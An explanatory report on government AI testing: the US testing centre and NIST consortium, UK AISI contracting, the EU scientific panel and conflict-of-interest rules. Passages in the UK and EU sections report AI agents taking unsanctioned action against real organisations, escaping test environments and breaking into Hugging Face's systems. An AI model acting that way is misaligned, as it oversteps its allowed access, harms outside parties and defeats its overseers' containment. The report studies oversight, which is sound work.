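# Consortia and outside evaluators in government AI safety testing: the record so far and the lessons of other safety regulators

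## Government AI testing and the ways outsiders take part

Public agencies test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out how capable and how dangerous they are. Each test, called an *evaluation*, examines what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the filters and training meant to stop a model from, for example, helping someone write malicious software. The two most prominent agencies are a centre within the US Commerce Department and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Neither can do everything with its own staff, because much of the expertise is in universities, specialist testing groups and the *developers*, the companies that build the models. An agency can bring in these outsiders, but some of them have a stake in the result.

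The American centre has had three names in three years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, launched it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and called for outside partners the next day (NIST, 2023). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is President Trump's September order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

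The centre's latest renaming has hardly changed its work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost word for word the tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and compares American models with foreign ones.

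### What an evaluation involves

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AISI in October 2024, describes its testing methods. The cheapest is automated. Software asks the model a long list of questions, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden on a target computer. Red-teamers, specialists in fields such as chemistry or hacking, probe what harmful help they can get from the model. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search.

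UK AISI allowed one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including the write-up, and several weeks for full red-teaming or an uplift study. It planned to run the longer tests only when the automated ones produced worrying results. The institute said it was an open question whether automated tests reliably catch what the longer ones would.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes a simple case. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run it, so CAISI had no trouble getting access. In April 2026 CAISI staff loaded the model onto cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. A badly configured model does poorly whatever its ability, so they checked their set-up by rerunning one public science exam, GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the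 result that DeepSeek had reported.

Next they ran nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to the set in advance, so they could not pick benchmarks by their results. Two of the nine were not public, which protects against the common problem that a developer may have trained its model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident. In one of these, CAISI's own PortBench, the model has to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

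To get from nine scores to one, the staff adapted a method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. The staff fitted all the abilities and difficulties together, gave each of the five fields equal weight, and put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points mean three times the odds of solving a given task.

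DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two. The written report went online on May 1. It included the scores and settings and acknowledged some limitations, including that staff had estimated the model's cyber score from only part of the tasks.

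CAISI reproduced the score it checked, and much of the gap comes from which tests each side ran, so the gap does not show that DeepSeek misreported anything. V4 Pro was nearly level with the best model on the mathematics exams, but on PortBench it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The eight-month figure also depends on the choice of tests. UK AISI looked only at cyber skills and found that V4 Pro and another open model performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier.

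Government staff ran this evaluation, but outsiders supplied some of the tests. The cyber tasks came from a platform at Arizona State University, the reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and one set of science problems from OpenAI, whose own models were in the comparison. There is no sign that OpenAI's problems tilted the result, since GPT-5.5 came first or tied for first on all nine benchmarks. Different people may design a test, run it and interpret the scores, so describing a test as "independent" can leave unclear which of them were independent.

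### Why governments look outside

Access is much harder when the developer keeps the weights to itself, as the leading American companies do with their strongest models, because testers can then see only what the developer allows. In July 2026 the British and American agencies jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights had not yet been released. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited the tests they could run, so they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for the other models. The agencies tested the closed American models in the same comparison without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, which an outsider cannot do without the developer's help.

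Government and the private sector also need each other's skills and information. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that testing whether a model would help a novice engineer a dangerous pathogen can take subject experts to write the questions, people who know how to get round safeguards, and sometimes classified data. Much of the technical expertise is in the private sector, which mostly can't get the classified data. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes the same point from a developer's perspective, citing the government's knowledge of national security and the company's experience of running AI systems at a very large scale.

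An evaluator also has to contain the model it is testing, so it needs security engineers as well as scientists. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

UK AISI has found that agents show more capability when evaluators let them use more computing power, so an agency that cannot afford long runs will tend to underestimate what the models it tests can do. CAISI has only $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). People who can do this work can usually earn far more at a developer than in the civil service, though UK AISI hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford in its first months.

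### Conflict of interest and capture

A *conflict of interest* is a stake, financial or other, that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one result. The developer has an obvious stake. Thurnherr and colleagues add that an outside testing firm also has one if it depends on repeat business from the companies it tests, because it may lose the next job if its report is harsh. A conflict of interest is a reason to have someone without that stake check the result, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

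Governments also have a stake in the results. CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards, so the political leaders it answers to welcome a report that a Chinese model lags. That makes it important that CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance for its DeepSeek evaluation.

*Capture* is the drift of a regulator towards serving the industry it oversees. It is slower than a conflict of interest and harder to blame on any one person. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator that gets its data, methods and recruits from a few companies may come to share their views. ABC News reported in November 2026 that critics of CAISSI, whose officials now report informally to the White House, had told the Associated Press they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology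 industry.

### Five arrangements

Thurnherr and colleagues identify four ways to develop evaluations: the agency does it alone, the agency hires experts to work alongside it, someone funds third parties to work independently, or the AI developer does it. These categories don't cover who may act on the results, which other safety regulators have decided in more ways than AI agencies have so far. The five arrangements below are ordered by how much outsiders decide, from least to most.

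An *advisory committee* is a panel of outside experts that advises a regulator, but the regulator makes the final decision. The members normally review evidence from others rather than do tests themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks such panels about new drugs and may overrule their votes.

A research *consortium* is a standing group of companies, universities and other bodies that works with an agency under a common agreement. The American example is the NIST AI Consortium, which dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026 (The National, 2026). Its members sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a US contract for sharing research work between a federal laboratory and outside parties. NIST expected them to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space. Members' influence over how everyone tests can be considerable, but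 the agreement gives them no say over any particular model.

Contracted evaluators test particular models. The agency hires a firm, a university group or a non-profit to build or run a test, then decides how to act on the results. Thurnherr and colleagues think this suits work that needs both rare skills and classified information, though it takes extra coordination. Grants give researchers more freedom to experiment than contracts do, but the agency knows less about how they built the test.

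*Accreditation* is an authority's formal recognition that a testing organisation is competent and independent enough to do a given job. Typically the developer then chooses a tester from the accredited list and pays for the testing. Testers' authority varies. An EU *notified body*, a private organisation that a member state designates to check products such as medical devices before sale, issues the certificate itself. In the North American scheme for cryptographic products, accredited laboratories do the testing and government agencies issue the certificate. AI tests may not be good enough to support a certificate of safety. UK AISI thought in 2024 that the science was not mature enough for one.

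*Delegation* is an arrangement in which a regulator lets private parties carry out checks or issue approvals in its name. At its furthest, it gives this role to the developer's own employees. American aviation largely works this way, with an aircraft maker's own engineers approving parts of the design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Trump's request to AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" was not delegation in this sense, because nobody at those companies acts in a regulator's name or under its supervision.

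| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the model | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | The agency | The agency appoints the panel | Usually not the panel, which reads others' evidence | The agency |
| Research consortium | Members mostly cover their own costs; the agency pays its staff | The agency admits members; there is often no tester for a given model | Members see models that someone contributes to a shared project | The agency, on what guidance to issue; the consortium rules on no model |
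| Contracted evaluator | The agency | The agency | The evaluator, as far as the developer or the law allows | The agency |
| Accredited private tester | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The tester, under its contract with the developer | The tester or the authority, depending on the scheme |
| Delegation to the developer's staff | The developer | The developer proposes people or a unit; the regulator approves | The developer's staff, with the fullest access of all | The staff, in the regulator's name; the regulator can take the decision back |

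The last column applies only if there is a public decision to make. CAISSI's agreements with developers are voluntary and give it no power to block a release. When it tests a model before launch, the developer still decides whether to release it, whoever did the testing. Real programmes also combine rows. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, two governments ran the tests, but Carnegie Mellon University created the main benchmark.

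### Three meanings of "works"

Whether any of these arrangements works depends on what it is for. One aim is *better test methods*, and the sign of success is that other people adopt the tools and get more reliable results with them. Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI wrote, meets at least the first condition, since CAISI used it for the agent tasks in the DeepSeek evaluation.

Another aim is *true findings about particular models*. A good method helps, but the evaluator also needs enough access, enough time and the freedom to report a bad result. The best evidence that a finding is true is a *back-check*, in which someone else repeats a sample of the work to check the first report. CAISI's rerun of DeepSeek's science score was a small back-check.

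Of the three aims, the public presumably cares most about *decisions that reduce harm*, such as a developer repairing a safeguard or delaying a launch, or a government preparing for a threat. UK AISI wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given government testers deep access, including non-public details of their safeguards, and that the joint work served to find and fix weaknesses. The UK government also credits the institute's findings with strengthening safeguards in real systems. But these accounts come from the participants, and repairing a weakness does not necessarily prevent harm. This aim is by far the hardest to measure.

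An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISSI's draft guidance on methods for uplift studies, but ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. Outsiders can therefore judge its methods better than its recent findings. A finding can also be true but arrive too late for the decision that mattered. CAISI published its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro when anyone could already download the model.

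## What the US consortium has done since 2024

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice that founded the group, set three aims. Members would share knowledge, do joint research, and help evaluate "test systems and prototypes" so that NIST could learn to measure AI better. The notice also listed nine tasks, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments, and guidance on red-teaming and on authenticating digital content. NIST promised the work would be "open and transparent".

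All of this work concerns methods, so it is fairer to judge the consortium by whether it has produced methods that other people use than by its lack of findings on particular models. The public evidence that it has done so is thin, consisting of a reporting template, some groundwork on misuse, and six new projects that NIST expected to start in August 2026.

### How an organisation joins

An applicant sends NIST a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The letter should contain no trade secrets, because NIST will not treat it as confidential. NIST screens applicants under internal procedures and picks from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Selected applicants sign the CRADA, or a separate agreement if the law bars them from signing a CRADA. VentureBeat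 reported at the launch in 2024 that members also had to pay $1,000 a year. At that rate, even 280 members would bring in only about $280,000 a year, so the fee can't pay for much research.

Individuals can't join the consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, states that a member's agreement must name every person who contributes, even someone who helps briefly and never deals with NIST. A university that wants to add a graduate student has to wait until NIST has completed an amendment naming the student. NIST therefore knows who is involved, but a project can't quickly bring in a specialist when it runs into a problem.

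Admitting members first come, first served helps the consortium build a broad membership but does little to select for skill or independence. Neither the founding notice nor the 2026 FAQs mention a check for conflicts of interest. The consortium needs such a check less than a testing firm does, because it doesn't rule on any model. It still needs one somewhat, because its members help draft standards that others may later use to test the members' own models.

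### Who belongs

NIST received more than 600 letters in the 75 days after its call. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium in February 2024, it had more than 200 members. NIST counted more than 290 that December and more than 280 in May 2026, so membership seems to have levelled off after the first year.

The NIST list of founding members includes most of the leading American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI is not on it. Several groups that specialise in testing developers' models also joined, including METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific brought knowledge of biological threats. The universities included Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Princeton and Johns Hopkins, and the civil society groups included the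 Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

At the launch NIST called this the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date. That may be true, but many of the members use AI rather than test it, including at least seven banks, a tractor maker (Deere), a seed company and the New York Public Library. Such members can be very useful in writing a template that ordinary organisations will have to fill in. It's hard to see what they would add to a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Nothing public shows how NIST divided the work between the two kinds of member.

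### What the first year produced

When it launched the consortium, NIST promised guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content (text, images or sound generated by AI). Members worked on five similar areas in 2024: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. They first met in person on December 7, 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* is short, but it is the fullest public account of their work up to then.

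Members presented three main pieces of work. The first was a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage risks under NIST's Generative AI Profile, an existing guide to the dangers of systems that produce text and images. Another group presented findings on how to test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering capability measurement, threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and test design. The third piece of work concerned safeguards for models that companies offer as an online service, which lets them watch for and block deliberate misuse.

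The template is the most concrete of these. NIST described the chemical and biological work as "identifying paths" to better evaluation and the safeguards work as an assessment of challenges and next steps. Both descriptions sound like groundwork. NIST's account did not mention a finished benchmark or a shared testing environment, though both were among the nine tasks. But ten months is not long for volunteers from nearly 300 organisations, and a good benchmark can take a specialist team about that long.

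The consortium's influence on NIST's own guidance is harder to judge. Synthetic content was one of the consortium's five areas, and two of the three presentations dealt with misuse, so members probably influenced what NIST wrote on those subjects. But NIST doesn't credit them with any particular passage or recommendation in its account of the plenary. Members' work is easiest to distinguish from NIST's in the case of the Generative AI Profile, because members worked on a template for applying the Profile.

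Government staff did other work that a reader might credit to the consortium. CAISI staff ran the DeepSeek evaluation. Outsiders supplied tests for it, but nothing indicates that they did so through the consortium. NIST also has a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, for grading models' performance in selected areas, as *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July.

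Many members have praised the consortium, but mostly at the beginning. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* collects dozens of their statements. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's chief executive, welcomed how seriously the project took the difficulty of measuring AI, and Apollo Research hoped it would help form a robust field of AI evaluations. Amazon wanted to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers". Civic Hacker, a small software company, was unusual in listing what it was contributing: staff, software, prototypes and memos. These statements are good evidence that serious evaluators thought the consortium worth joining, but they don't show whether it proved worth their time.

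Critics raised two problems, money and secrecy. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that the AI Safety Institute, which housed the consortium, was an "unfunded mandate" because President Biden had created the work by executive order without new money from Congress. The complaint most relevant to the group's record came in May 2026, when FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing and that NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly too strong, given the published account of the plenary. But that account is one short web announcement, which falls well short of the open and transparent work that was promised and doesn't let outsiders judge whether the consortium has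 been productive.

### The quiet period, 2025 to May 2026

At the plenary, NIST said it expected to take new applications in 2025, but it did not call for them until May 29, 2026. Most of what is known about the intervening period concerns the agency that houses the consortium rather than the consortium itself.

The founding notice had tied the project to Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By late February, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025), NIST employees were bracing for firings, particularly in the AI Safety Institute. The institute became CAISI in June. NIST was still not accepting new letters from organisations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), updated that month. In July the administration's AI Action Plan gave the consortium the new purpose of working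 with industry on measurement science that would promote AI development. NIST created a web page for new applicants in December 2025, five months before the formal call.

NIST's statements conflict on whether members did any work in this period. In the call for members, NIST (2026) described the consortium's research activities as "ongoing". Two months later, it wrote in the FAQs that it expected them to "resume in earnest in August 2026". It also announced that it was "restarting" the task group on chemical and biological security, so at least that group had stopped. NIST sent amendments to members who held original agreements, so some of those agreements remained in force.

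The consortium most likely continued to exist legally but did little or nothing as a body, though some task groups may have kept meeting without announcing it. Either way, the interruption of the chemical and biological group is a loss, because few people have the relevant knowledge. The members still had their expertise in 2025, but they could use it through the consortium only while the agency was able and willing to convene them, which is a weakness of this kind of arrangement.

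### Six task groups and a different mission

The relaunched consortium has six task groups, which NIST announced along with the new name:

- The *zero drafts* group writes early versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems. A zero draft is meant to be as thorough as possible, and NIST then submits it to the private bodies that agree formal standards.
- The annotation group supports a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI.
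- The evaluation and measurement methods group collects and ranks the open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
- The documentation cards group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
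- The chemical and biological security group, restarted from the old consortium, shares new approaches to measurement in those fields.

This plan is in some ways better than the old one, because a zero draft or a documentation template is a definite product, while a title such as "evaluations" could cover almost anything. The zero drafts will also be the clearest way to judge whether the consortium is succeeding, because outsiders will be able to see whether standards bodies adopt them and whether testers use the result. But red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups, although the BENGAL group's work on attacks overlaps with red-teaming.

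The consortium's mission has changed more than its projects. In 2023 NIST wanted techniques and metrics to promote "safe and trustworthy" AI. In May 2026 it wanted them to promote "the development and use of AI", and the consortium's goals now include encouraging the use of American AI technology. The page for joining the consortium, which NIST updated in October 2026, follows Trump's order on wording and refers to promoting "super intelligence".

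In 2023, NIST listed 17 fields of expertise that it expected from members. By the October 2026 list, it had dropped seven of them: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, human-AI teaming, and "socio-technical methodologies", which study how people and institutions use a system. It had added one, security vulnerabilities. The fields closest to measurement all remain, including testing methods, explainability and psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities). The new consortium would therefore have almost as much use for an expert in benchmark design as the old one did, but much less for someone who studies AI's effects on tenants or job applicants.

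The consortium's goal of encouraging adoption could also weaken the standards. Developers already had a reason to prefer tests that their products pass easily, and the consortium now shares some of that interest. There is no evidence so far that this has weakened a standard, but the new task groups have had only a few months. Their drafts would be the place to look for such evidence.

According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST will confine any national-security research to separate groups, choose their participants at its sole discretion, and hold them to extra security requirements. If that works, a few qualified members could handle dangerous material even though the consortium's membership is broad.

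### What members may say

The 2026 amendment to the CRADA prescribes how members may describe the consortium in public. A member may state that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science. The prescribed wording also includes a disclaimer that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and endorses none. In its FAQs, NIST tells members to make no other public statements and warns of unspecified "appropriate action" if they do. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST drafts of op-eds and similar pieces for its public affairs office to review and clear.

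Such a rule is reasonable because many members sell AI products, and customers could easily mistake membership in a government consortium for a seal of approval. In its 2024 statement about joining, for example, Backpack Healthcare promoted itself as the consortium's only pediatric mental health company. Most of the statements NIST published that year would go beyond the text it now allows.

But the rule also covers criticism. If METR or a university team concluded that developers had made a zero draft too weak, the FAQs as written would bar it from saying so publicly without NIST's clearance. A narrower rule, forbidding members to imply that NIST endorses them, would prevent the misleading advertising and leave them free to object. The restriction applies to statements about the consortium, so members can presumably still publish their own AI research. The answer about op-eds isn't explicitly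 limited to pieces about the consortium, though that is probably what NIST means.

The publicity rule would be less of a problem if NIST published a good deal itself, but the wording on openness has also changed. In 2023 the work was to be "open and transparent and provide a hub for interested parties". The October 2026 page keeps the hub but drops "open and transparent", and it offers the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes to members. Because NIST decides what to release and members are limited in what they may add, the public may learn little about disagreements inside the group, where any pressure from developers would be most likely to show.

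### Where the testing happens

The sentence about commercial products keeps NIST from appearing to endorse anything. It also describes the consortium's role in the American system, which is to develop methods, not to test companies' models for the government. Members could still contribute a model to a shared project and try a new benchmark on it, much like the "test systems and prototypes" in the 2023 notice. They would learn whether the benchmark gives stable and sensible results, but would not issue a finding on whether the model is dangerous.

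Findings of that kind come from agreements between the government's AI testing centre and individual developers. The first two were with Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

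Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with the centre in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other federal agencies can take part and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

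| | Consortium | Testing agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs with the government | Any organisation that NIST screens and selects | One developer at a time |
| Size | More than 280 members | At least five developers by May 2026 |
| What the outsider provides | Expertise, data, models, products or facilities for shared projects | Access to its own models, before and after release |
| Who does the work | Members' named staff, together with NIST | Government evaluators |
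| Main product | Draft standards, templates and methods | Findings about particular models, for the government and the developer |

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements came less than four weeks before the consortium relaunched under a name without the word "safety". The two events are compatible because the administration was strengthening its direct access to developers to deal with dangerous models, while steering the consortium towards standards and adoption.

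Developers would want to keep the consortium separate from government testing because a company is unlikely to give an unreleased model with its safeguards removed to a group that includes its main competitors. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part in both. xAI was not a founding member of the consortium but still agreed to government testing, which suggests that a developer doesn't need the consortium to arrange such testing.

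The separation weakens the testing methods. An outside evaluator in the consortium can help write a test for biological misuse, but membership gives it no right to see how the strongest unreleased models perform on that test. Some evaluators arrange access directly with developers. The others depend on what the government shares, and ABC News reports that the centre no longer publishes its research. They also cannot easily check the current terms of testing, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

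## Outside experts in British, European and international AI testing

Britain and the European Union involve outsiders more directly in testing than the American consortium does. UK AISI runs evaluations with its own staff and hires specialists for particular jobs. The EU relies more heavily on outsiders. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, pays consortia to build tests and consults a panel of 60 independent experts. The unit responsible had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

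### UK AISI's staff and contractors

UK AISI's technical staff plan the institute's evaluations, run most of them and decide what to conclude. They use outside experts mainly for knowledge that few civil servants have. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the institute, advertised a contract to extend the institute's tests on "dual use" chemistry and biology, meaning knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. The contractor was to help the institute's team develop and run the evaluations. The contract was worth £950,000, more than a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

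Sometimes the institute needs an outside body mainly to hire people. The institute hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that outside scientists write under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) explained that the ministry needed an organisation to find, employ and pay the technical specialists for the next edition. DSIT awarded a £720,000 contract for this work in May 2025.

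UK AISI also gives grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Funding from a developer is less worrying here than in a test of the developer's own model, because the grants pay for general methods, but it still gives the developer an interest in which methods researchers pursue.

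The institute's Inspect software makes it easier to divide the work. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. A university can write the tasks and the scorer, and a government can run them on a model that the university isn't allowed to see. But two agencies using the same software may share the same bugs, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it looks.

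The Kimi K3 evaluation worked in much this way, so Carnegie Mellon University, which wrote the main benchmark, did not have to judge the model. But the agencies relied so heavily on that benchmark that any flaw in its tasks would have affected their finding.

### Britain's plan for private testers

DSIT also wants to build up a private market in AI *assurance*, a broad term for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and works as intended. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in this market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. Much of their work, such as auditing a company's software for bias, differs greatly from testing whether a frontier model can help build a weapon.

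The ministry considered certifying individual assurers, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals. It found that firms offer such varied services that common accreditation requirements would be hard to write. It also worried that certifying a process could imply a consensus on good practice that does not exist, and make it harder for firms to update their methods. None of the bodies already offering certificates of skill was accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service.

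DSIT planned to convene a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics, help define the skills assurers need, and list the information they require from customers. The department also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026.

Like NIST's consortium, this one is meant to produce shared groundwork rather than findings about particular models, but it focuses on testers instead of tests. A code of ethics and a skills framework could help buyers tell competent assurers from bad ones. They would do little about the other obstacle DSIT identified: companies often refuse to share information about their systems, sometimes for commercial reasons. The ministry proposed guidelines on what companies should share and said it would explore ways to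 put them into practice later, but this does not yet give assurers a right to see anything.

### How the EU chose its scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal powers that the British and American testing agencies lack. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

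A scientific panel advises the office on using these powers. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the members on June 1, 2026, two months before the powers began. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and take part as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers.

Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). The areas included evaluating models, assessing cyber risks and measuring the computing power used in training. The Commission had to appoint one to three people from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates applied. People from these countries had to make up at least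 four-fifths of the panel.

The national limits could exclude a very good fourth candidate from Germany, for example, but the panel is not obviously weak. Its members include Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and the European Commission reports that most of them work in academia. The limits also do not prevent several members from coming from one institution. According to the University of Cambridge, three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work at the same Cambridge research centre, and two more used to work there.

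### Conflict-of-interest rules

During their term of office, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they must also declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The declaration form covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and research funding over the previous five years, and current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

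These rules are much stricter than anything NIST has published for its consortium, but looser than those the Commission first proposed. The draft would have barred experts with any conflict of interest, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains, while the final version requires independence from AI providers. Working for a think tank or a copyright holder doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

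The narrower rule is probably better. Many people who know how frontier models behave have worked at a developer or received money from one, and a ban on every past or indirect connection would exclude them. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now sits on the panel. Publishing his past employment lets others take it into account.

The ban applies to an expert's own contracts, but the regulation does not specify whether it also covers an expert whose employer tests models for a developer. The application form includes a question about support for the applicant's research organisation, so such a connection should at least be disclosed. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which together provide the panel's secretariat, then have to manage it.

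### The alert and what the panel has done with its powers

The panel's most distinctive power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

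Members can start work on an alert without an invitation from the AI Office. At least 31 of the 60 must then vote for it. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require the provider to act, or close the case. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer.

This gives outside experts a formal way to press a reluctant regulator, which members of the American consortium lack. But the AI Office keeps control at several points. To get a developer's documents, a panel member must win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and then persuade the office that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the few members assigned to the task may see what the developer sends. The office must give the panel its reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation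 doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid. A worried expert may still prepare one, but the lack of pay makes a long investigation harder for someone with a full-time university job.

The panel has begun work, but mostly as an adviser. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it was uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

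The panel held a special meeting about such incidents on October 9. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and changes the companies had made as a result. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, so it is hard to tell how much the experts added.

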